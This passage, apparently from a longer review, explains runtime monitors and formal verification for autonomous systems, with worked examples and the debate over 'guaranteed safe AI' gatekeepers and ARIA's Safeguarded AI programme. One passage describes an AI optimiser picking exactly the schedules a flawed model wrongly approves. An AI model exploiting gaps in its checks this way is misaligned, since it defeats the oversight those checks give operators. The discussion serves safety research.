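ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks whether the verified model allows the chosen action. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, this monitor rejects acceleration, and the car brakes and stops within 28.6 metres. A model monitor compares the car's observed motion with the model's equations. After half a second of braking, the speed should be between 15.5 and 16.5 metres per second if the disturbance is at most 1 in either direction. On ice it might still be 18.5, and the monitor would report that the model does not fit.

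The proof covers every state that the model can reach from a safe start. ModelPlex constructs an arithmetic formula that is true only if the model could have moved from the previous state to the current one. If every step so far has passed this test, the steps form a possible run of the model, and the proof covers the current state. The formula comes with a proof of correctness, but it may be stricter than necessary and so raise false alarms.

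Fulton and Platzer use these monitors to restrict a controller that learns by trial and error. While the model fits, the controller may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. When the model monitor's check fails, the controller may try any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that no longer applies. In experiments, the controller quickly returned to behaviour that fitted the model when rewarded for doing so, but it has no safety guarantee until it returns.

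They also describe a version that starts with several models, such as one for a dry road and one for an icy road. It allows only actions that are safe under every model that the data have not yet ruled out. This protects the car if one of the models is right.

### The weakest assumption about a neural network

ModelPlex needs the car's position and speed, which may come from a neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from the safety requirement to the network outputs that would satisfy it.

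The example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading. In the simplest version, the position is left, centre or right, and the heading is left, straight or right. The controller responds to each estimate by steering left, steering right or going straight.

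Păsăreanu and colleagues model the controller and the aircraft's motion but leave out the camera and the network, so the network's estimates may take any value. An algorithm finds the sequences of estimates that lead to a violation and removes them. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which permits every error that doesn't lead to a violation. For example, suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. The network may wrongly place the aircraft at the centre as long as it reports the rightward heading, because the controller steers left in either case.

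Testers can apply such a rule to images labelled with the aircraft's true position, but a moving aircraft has no such labels. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that refers only to the estimates, which can serve as a runtime monitor. It is stricter because it must reject any sequence of estimates that is compatible with an unsafe true path. The monitor has seven states in the simplest version and 301 states when the network has 303 possible outputs. A laptop computed the larger one in 82 seconds.

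Such a monitor can guarantee safety even though every estimate might be wrong, because the modelled aircraft starts on the centre line and responds to each steering command in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the path. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach without a violation, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft from its starting point and its commands. The guarantee now depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion, and no longer on the network's accuracy. If a gust pushes the real aircraft to the right, the monitor will go on checking estimates as if the aircraft were still at the centre.

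Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would raise an alarm. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run grew longer. The same is true of any alarm that can recur, so the aircraft will eventually need its fallback, which on a taxiway can be to stop.

### Combining several monitors

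A monitor can often give only a probability that a precondition holds, and a proof usually has several preconditions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022), Ivan Ruchkin and colleagues write the condition for safety as a logical formula over the preconditions, build a monitor for each one to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine these estimates into a confidence that the guarantee applies. The estimates must be calibrated, so that when a monitor reports 90%, its precondition holds about nine times in ten.

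Suppose a proof assumes accurate position estimates and normal braking, and monitors put the probabilities of these assumptions holding at 95% and 90%, respectively. If the two are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 85% to 90%. The range widens as assumptions are added. Ten assumptions at 95% each would all hold with a probability of about 60% if they were independent, but without independence the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Independence is often doubtful because, for example, heavy rain can affect both the camera and the brakes.

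In two case studies, the combined confidence predicted safety violations and was better calibrated than the individual monitors. But a distribution shift can make the confidence values wrong, and the formula includes only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down.

### Certified control

A monitor that checks whether the road is clear needs its own perception system, which may be as hard to verify as the controller's. Daniel Jackson of MIT and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Certified Control* (2021). The main controller must provide evidence, called a certificate, that its proposed action is safe, and a small verified program checks the certificate. This resembles mathematics, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

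For example, a car's controller might support a request to continue with points measured by a laser scanner across the lane ahead. The checker confirms that the scanner signed each point, that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, and that the gaps between points are too small to hide a person. If the controller's neural network overlooked a parked lorry, the controller still could not produce a valid certificate, because the points on the lorry would be too close and leaving them out would create a large gap.

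The checker doesn't need to recognise lorries, but its guarantee still has the precondition that the laser measures the nearest surface. A mirror-like panel can deflect the beam towards something farther away, and the scanner would then sign a wrong distance. In heavy snow, points reflected from snowflakes could make every certificate fail, and the car would stop on a clear road.

### What a passed check leaves open

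A monitor can expose a violation, but a passed check does not prove that there is none. If mud makes the distance sensor of the car on the straight road return 40 metres whatever is ahead, the model monitor detects the fault once the car has moved, because the reading should have fallen. If the sensor instead always reads 10 metres too high, the monitor misses the fault, because a constant error does not change the difference between readings, which still matches the model's prediction.

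With the second fault, the sensor reads 44 metres when the obstacle is 34 metres away. The controller monitor permits the car to accelerate for another half second. With no disturbance, the car is then 23.75 metres from the obstacle and needs 27.6 metres to stop. The car passes every check until it hits the obstacle, when the sensor still reads 10 metres of free road.

Monitors often share the controller's errors because both read the same sensors. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company called STATE16, uses the term "silent failure" for a system that keeps running with high confidence on a wrong picture of the world. Its example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. The robot travels 0.3 metres before it can react, needs 0.45 metres to brake and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres of free space. If only 0.8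 metres is confirmed to be free, the monitor should stop the robot. But if both the planner and the monitor use an outdated map that leaves out a pallet, the robot drives into the pallet even though the calculation is correct.

The same problem affects more elaborate monitors. Self-driving cars typically build an internal model of the road and the objects on it, and a monitor can simulate each proposed action in that model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept that engineers can verify such a monitor to a high standard, but point out that it depends on the model being accurate. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the simulation, and the monitor can approve an action that would hit them. Adding a detector for unfamiliar images helps only within the limits set by the theorems on learned perception.

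A finite record, however accurate, cannot always show whether a property holds. A single low reading refutes "the measured gap never falls below 10 metres", but no number of higher readings confirms it for the future. An answer confirms "the nurse will eventually answer this alarm", but no delay refutes it. No finite record can confirm or refute "every alarm will eventually be answered", because a late answer or another alarm may still come. Adding a deadline makes this last property easier to monitor. If the nurse must answer every alarm within a minute, the monitor can report a violation once a minute passes without an answer, although it still cannot confirm that the nurse will answer the next alarm in time.

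### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a precondition fails in one check out of 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of failures but also raises an alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. A million checks then produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition fails | 99 | 1 |
| Precondition holds | 9,999 | 989,901 |

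Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is about 1 in 100. If the monitor checks 20 camera images a second, it raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. The car would be unusable and dangerous if it braked at every alarm, and if it warned the driver instead, the driver would soon ignore the warnings.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then usually miss more violations. They can also require two alarms in a row. If errors in successive images were independent and each violation lasted through both checks, this would reduce false alarms to 1 in 10,000 pairs of checks and still detect 98% of violations. But a low sun that causes an error in one image will probably cause another in the next, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for a second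 alarm also takes time.

### Late alarms and imperfect fallbacks

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. Suppose the car on the straight road starts to brake 40 metres before the obstacle, but because of ice it slows by only 3 metres per second every second. The model monitor detects this half a second later. By then the car is about 30 metres from the obstacle and needs 57 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 46 kilometres an hour. To prevent this, engineers would have to assume icy roads from the start, and the car would drive more slowly even on dry ones.

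The fallback has preconditions too. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The braking system needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how the vehicle moves. They consider strong assurance feasible within a narrow operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work), such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour.

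The assurance does not apply outside that domain. Emergency braking may engage unnecessarily, perhaps because the main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle. It may also stop the car suddenly when a small, early reduction in speed would have been enough, which may cause a collision from behind. It does not protect against other hazards, such as a car approaching from the side.

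Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer that uses machine learning to build a second, simpler model of the road. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. The middle layer could treat the object as an unknown obstacle much earlier and make the car change lanes. Nobody can fully assure this layer, but it only has to reduce how often the emergency system acts. Its value depends on whether it fails in different situations from the main system, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge is hard to show in any particular case.

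They also consider having several emergency systems, such as one for highways and one for city traffic, with a selector that activates the right one. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the type of road. They expect this to be fairly simple, but the choice of emergency system would then depend on another perception component.

### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla concerns a runtime monitor in cars already on the road. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added what the regulator calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

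According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after identifying four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that 3.2 million vehicles are affected and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash.

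An alert must come early enough for the driver to take over. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 30 metres per second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car travels 45 metres before the brakes engage and 56 metres afterwards, so the alert must come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach the other vehicle at its original speed. Drivers can also see fog, which gives them evidence separate from the sensors, but they may not realise that it impairs the cameras more than their own sight.

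Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency was also concerned that even the updated monitor failed to warn drivers properly, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

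The monitor's failure rate cannot be calculated from these nine crashes, because investigators started from crashes and so did not count the times a timely warning prevented one. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requires the company to supply the missing figures on how often the monitor was right and wrong, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not, and to state which thresholds it used. Tesla must also give the time from when an obstruction first comes into view until the monitor recognises it, and until the driver receives an alert. The letter also asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, but Tesla can list only those its engineers have thought of or encountered.

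The agency also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes made the system miss more real hazards. Another question is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also take longer to notice a real one.

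Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In early December the investigation appeared to be still open, with no recall announced.

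## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers propose that a powerful AI system should be allowed to act only after a program has proved that the action is acceptably safe according to a model of the world. This would give such models a much larger role than they have in runtime monitors. Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

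*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment behaves and responds to the AI system. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check this certificate.

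In Jackson's terms, the world model is the environment assertion, E, and the AI system's behaviour takes the place of S. The safety specification corresponds to his requirement, R, because it concerns effects in the world. The verifier shows that R follows from E and S.

The guarantee may be a probability. Write M for the world model, φ for the safety specification and A for the AI system. A typical guarantee is then

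P_M(A violates φ) ≤ δ,

where the subscript means that the verifier calculates the probability inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification. That is a condition on the world, and the verifier has only the model to work from, so it cannot check this condition.

Suppose an AI system plans which power stations should run tomorrow. The world model describes demand, power lines and breakdowns, and the safety specification requires every line to stay below its maximum load with a probability of at least 99.99%. If a schedule fails the verifier's check, the grid runs on a simpler schedule. The verifier examines only the schedule, so nobody has to understand the AI system that produced it.

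Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that large neural networks are far too big for verification tools. This is a strong objection to proofs about a network's internal workings, but it does not apply to proofs about a schedule.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to check the AI system's plans against all of them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) similarly assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do, but fewer of the AI system's plans will pass.

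### Provable hardware and sensors

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), subtitled "The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and 14 others, and both papers argue that testing alone is not enough. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts guarantees that are probabilities calculated in an uncertain model. *Provably Safe Systems* proposes physical devices with proofs of what they cannot do, such as chips that work only in a permitted place, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and sensors that detect tampering and erase their private keys.

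A proof about such a sensor would need a physical model of every way to tamper with it. Even then, the sensor could measure the wrong thing, as a sealed thermometer does when someone packs it in ice.

Defenders of the stronger claims reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss world models that engineers would prove to be sound simplifications of those laws, and acknowledge that this would take immense computation. Engineers currently measure many properties of materials because they cannot calculate them from fundamental physics. The laws also don't specify the present state of the world, so engineers might use them to predict what a muddy sensor will return, but would still need to find out whether a particular sensor is muddy.

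The defenders also argue that nobody needs to verify every existing machine, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. This is a good answer to people who cite the halting problem, and it also works for some physical preconditions, as with the lift gate that cuts the motor's circuit. It doesn't work for preconditions about the weather or the people who use the machine, because engineers cannot redesign those.

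### Whether the model can be good enough

The most detailed criticism comes from Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence published in 2025, quotes Dickson as arguing that proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about simplified and uncertain representations of it. Smith made a similar argument in 1985. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely.

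Hatfield-Dodds likewise objects that a world model only shifts the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be imprecise and still correct. If a model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more.

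The same idea is the reply to Dickson's objection about initial conditions. Dickson argues that a proof about the world needs detailed and complete data about its starting state. Suppose a tank warms by at most 2 degrees an hour and starts somewhere between 20 and 30 degrees. After five hours, it is at most

30 + (2 × 5) = 40 degrees.

The guarantee requires only that the tank starts at 30 degrees or less, so Dickson's demand for complete data is too strong. Someone must still establish that the tank meets this condition. If a faulty thermometer reads 25 when the tank is at 45, the tank may reach 55.

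Dalrymple and colleagues propose including doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a plan is proved safe in the model for n steps, they conclude that it is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

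A value of ε that engineers measured on ordinary plans may also be far too low for the plans an AI system chooses. Suppose the grid model is right about all but 10 of 10,000 possible schedules, and it approves those 10 even though they would overload a line. If they look cheapest because the model leaves out the overload, a system that searches for the cheapest approved schedule will always choose one of them. The model is then wrong about every schedule the grid runs, even though it is wrong about only 0.1% of possible schedules. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar effect in safety specifications, where a measure that usually tracks harm can stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure.

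Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also answer doubts about modelling by arguing that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model accurately too. This doesn't follow, because an AI system needs only one harmful plan that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to rule out all of them.

Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, as seL4's developers do, but writing them down does not make them true. Models can still improve safety without proof that their assumptions hold, as they have in bridge building. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering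 theory later helped to reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help with proofs much more than with models and specifications. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that AI assistants will draft models that human experts then check. Progress on proofs has since been fast, as Claude's software proofs show. There is less evidence of such progress on models of the physical world. Even Akinwande and colleagues' improved image model has no proved connection to a real camera.

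### Safety in an open world

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected more generally, in a comment on a proposal for provably safe self-driving cars, that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". An open world is one in which things can happen that the designers never considered. Dietterich argues that a proof would require the system to measure perfectly how much it does not know, and that this is impossible. The theorems on detecting unfamiliar images partly support his argument for learned perception.

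One reply is to accept Dietterich's general claim but defend narrower guarantees, called "provable safety modulo assumptions". For a self-driving car, the assumptions might be that the sensors work within known error rates, the brakes perform as specified, and other road users follow certain rules. Engineers would then make progress by proving safety from fewer assumptions.

The name is more accurate than "provable safety", but the number of assumptions is a poor measure of progress. The single assumption "nothing unexpected happens" could replace a hundred specific ones but would be much harder to test. The strength of the evidence for each assumption and the consequences if it is false matter more.

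### A machine that makes only listed DNA

The strength of each side's case depends on the task. A DNA synthesiser makes DNA from a sequence of letters that a user types in. Suppose one has a list L of approved sequences and starts work on a requested sequence s only if

s ∈ L.

Programmers can prove that the software obeys this rule for every possible request, without relying on biology or assuming that the user is honest. But the machine refuses almost every possible sequence. There are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible sequences of 200 letters, so even an enormous list leaves out nearly all the harmless ones, including any that a researcher has just designed.

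Several preconditions remain:

- The listed sequences are harmless, even if someone joins several of them together.
- The chemistry produces the sequence that the software commands.
- The machine on the bench runs the verified software, and nobody can bypass it.
- Only authorised people can change the list.

Dickson emphasises how hard it is to show that the machine a buyer has is the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or backdoors. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These measures would still rely on assumptions about keys and manufacturing, but inspectors can examine those. Experts can also study each sequence before adding it to the list, instead of judging a new one with each user request. The defenders are largely right that a proof is useful for this task.

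Critics have in mind the much harder task of proving that any requested sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argues that it would take detailed simulations of viruses and human bodies.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a way to screen viruses that takes far less work than simulating a body. Software would compare every protein a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus's sequence only if no pair could help the virus enter a cell. For a virus with 10 proteins and a list of 5,000 human ones, that is 50,000 comparisons. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

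This improves on simulating a whole body, but its preconditions are demanding. The list of human proteins must be complete, and the model of each interaction must never miss a dangerous one. The check also covers only infection, and a toxin can harm someone without infecting any cells. The response acknowledges that its wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities.

### An assistant that must not mislead people

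Suppose a company wants to prove that its AI assistant never misleads anyone. A user asks whether a new medicine is safe, and the assistant correctly replies that nobody in the trial died. But the trial had only 12 patients. A statistician who knows this will draw no strong conclusion, while a worried parent may decide that the medicine is safe.

Whether the answer misleads depends on what the reader already believes. The statistician and the parent may type exactly the same question, so the program cannot tell from the question which of them is asking. It could give a longer answer that suits both, but a proof would have to cover every other reader too. Write B for the set of beliefs that readers might have. An answer a passes if

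for every b in B, a does not mislead a reader with beliefs b.

If B includes every belief a person could have, almost every useful answer will fail, because somebody could misunderstand it. Limiting B to the beliefs of sensible, well-informed readers would let many answers pass, but the guarantee would not cover the people most likely to be misled. The company would also need a formal definition of "mislead", and people disagree about what counts as misleading even in particular cases.

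Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that this difficulty is general. A world model meant to stop harmful actions must predict their effects on society as well as on physical objects. Theories in physics usually have clear limits within which they predict accurately, while theories of human behaviour have vaguer limits and are rarely claimed to predict what people will do. Worden adds that a model would need to represent what its user thinks, although people often misjudge one another's thoughts.

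Worden allows that a model could assign broad probabilities to human behaviour, which would make it more cautious about approving actions. This is much like the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues to model people as sets of possible behaviours, which would also lead to more refused actions. *AI and World Models* makes a conceptual argument, so it does not establish how many more actions would be refused. The number may be small for some tasks. For example, a grid operator can predict the total demand of a million homes without knowing when any particular person will use electricity.

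The two sides mostly agree about the assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. It recommends guaranteed safe AI for scientifically well-understood areas, such as power grids and supply chains.

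Programmers could still prove that the assistant meets narrower conditions on the data, for example that every quotation in its answers appears word for word in the document it cites. But an accurate quotation can mislead readers if it leaves out the sentence that follows.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods to provide quantitative guarantees in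 safety-critical uses.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the plan that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but let existing projects finish.

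Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from developing AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and may return to physical systems as its tools improve. It is due to end in late 2027.

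In early December 2026, ARIA was still building and testing its open-source toolkit. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA was also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. One of the earlier application teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and was working with companies to turn the models into usable tools. ARIA had not yet announced a physical system running under the kind of guarantee it originally planned to demonstrate.

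ARIA's stated reasons for the change of direction were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change does not show that such guarantees are impossible. But it did move the programme towards problems with fewer preconditions about the world. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), covers only attacks that consist of sending data to a computer. It excludes attacks that deceive people, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or measure a device's physical emissions. ARIA cites an estimate that the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

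ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use, so it planned to hire an independent team to attack the verified software. In each eight-week cycle, developers have six weeks to build and verify a component, and the attackers then have one week to try to break it.

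## Assuring a deployed system whose preconditions are unproved

Companies already operate machines whose preconditions nobody has proved, and someone has to decide whether each machine is safe enough. Write H for the event that the machine causes harm in a given hour, and A for the event that all the preconditions hold during that hour. Harm occurs either while the preconditions hold or while they don't, so

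P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).

A proof reduces P(H | A), the chance of harm given that the preconditions hold. Suppose it reduces this chance to one in a billion per hour, but the evidence for the preconditions supports a failure rate no better than one in ten thousand. The chance of harm is then at most

0.000000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000100001.

A proof a thousand times stronger would lower this bound by only about a thousandth of one percent, while evidence that the preconditions fail half as often would halve it.

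The bound is cautious because it counts every failed precondition as harm. If only one failure in a hundred hurts anyone, perhaps because the machine is light and slow, the second term falls to one in a million. Engineers can therefore lower the bound by making failures less harmful as well as less frequent, but they also need evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure.

### How much testing can establish

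Suppose a precondition fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The boundary is at

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

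To support a failure rate of one in ten thousand per hour, testers need 30,000 hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 100 delivery robots could do this in 300 hours each. To support a rate of one in a billion per hour, the same fleet would have to run day and night for about 3,400 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if an aircraft system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. Repairing faults during testing doesn't make such testing practical. In one experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 repairs and that finding the last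 of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

They did find an exception for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. This seldom helps with conditions on the world, because testers can't speed up the weather on a real street. They can speed it up in a simulator, but a simulator includes only the weather its designers thought of.

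Yet regulators do approve aircraft, whose catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion hours. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how. Without other information, n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n hours without failure. But if the developers can justify 95% confidence that the software contains no critical faults, the same n hours support a prediction of 10n more failure-free hours. Regulators can also start with evidence for a few aircraft over a few months, rather than for the fleet's whole lifetime, and use that experience to support the next period. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough.

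This reasoning suits software better than its surroundings. Code without critical faults stays that way until someone changes it, but a precondition about kerb heights can hold throughout the tests and fail when the council rebuilds a street.

### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months testing and reading the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that store data across several servers, each with a machine-checked proof. They report 16 bugs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

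| Where the bugs were | Number | Example of a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to networks and disks | 11 | One read from the network returns a client's whole request |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification forbids carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports an error if the proving program crashes |

Chapar's proof assumed that the network never loses or repeats messages, but its developers chose a protocol that allows both. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but didn't check for line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could insert extra commands, as in an SQL injection attack. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification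 to cover this protection.

The proofs mainly covered the protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their data consistent, and none of the bugs was in them. Users of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but the proofs do seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

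The faulty connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools usually amounted to only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit that tests these parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Preconditions about other software are relatively easy to test because a tester can deliberately drop or repeat messages, but the builders of a delivery robot cannot stage everything a pedestrian might do. The sample was only three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ in commercial software.

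### What cheaper proofs leave behind

Anthropic and the company Theorem took a few weeks to produce their October 2026 proofs for 123 software libraries, EconoTimes reports. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each library already had a fuzz test, a short program that feeds it random data to see whether it crashes. Software converted each test into a theorem stating that the test never fails on any input below a size limit. Claude then wrote a proof of each theorem, typically about 600,000 lines long, and an independent program called Rocq checked it.

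Nobody has to read those lines, but people still have to trust that the theorem expresses what they want, that the models of the processor and operating system match the real ones, and that the proof checker and the computer running it work.

Lim and colleagues use an invented library to show how the theorem can fall short. The library reads a stream of data in pieces, but it limits each read to the stream's total length instead of the length that remains. If the stream has 64 bytes, a first read of 40 bytes is harmless, but a second read of 40 runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is correct, but a program that reads twice may still crash. Anyone who relies on the proof for the whole library assumes that other programs use the library as the test does.

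In 29 of the real libraries, the fuzz tests used an average of 22.1% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues wrote broader tests that cover 89.3% and allow the functions to run in any legal order. They published these tests as open challenges because a proof must cover call sequences of any length.

The processor model can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard processor model on which the proof depended. Engineers are extending such proofs to x86 processors, which are more common than the RISC-V design used for the 123 libraries but harder to model. Leip (2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

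If an AI system writes both the statement and its proof, it may introduce a precondition that nothing can satisfy. The resulting guarantee is true but never applies. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a model that translates mathematics into formal language. The model was given the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45) and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

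Testing can expose some of these errors even after a proof is complete. Keel is a verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, and its developers ran about 64 million altered inputs through it without a crash. *Keel* (2026) explains that this kind of testing, called fuzzing, cannot add to a proof but does test what the proof assumes.

Making proofs easier to produce reduces risk, but unproved preconditions then account for a larger share of what remains. Suppose faults in a robot's code cause harm at most once in 1,000 hours, and its preconditions fail at most once in 10,000 hours. The bound on harm is 0.0011 per hour, and precondition failures account for 9% of it. If a proof cuts the bound on harm from code faults to once in a billion hours, the total bound falls to about 0.0001 per hour, an eleventh of what it was, and precondition failures account for more than 99.99% of it. Lim and colleagues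 similarly expect the gap between the theorem and real use to become "the dominant risk" for libraries as proofs get easier to produce.

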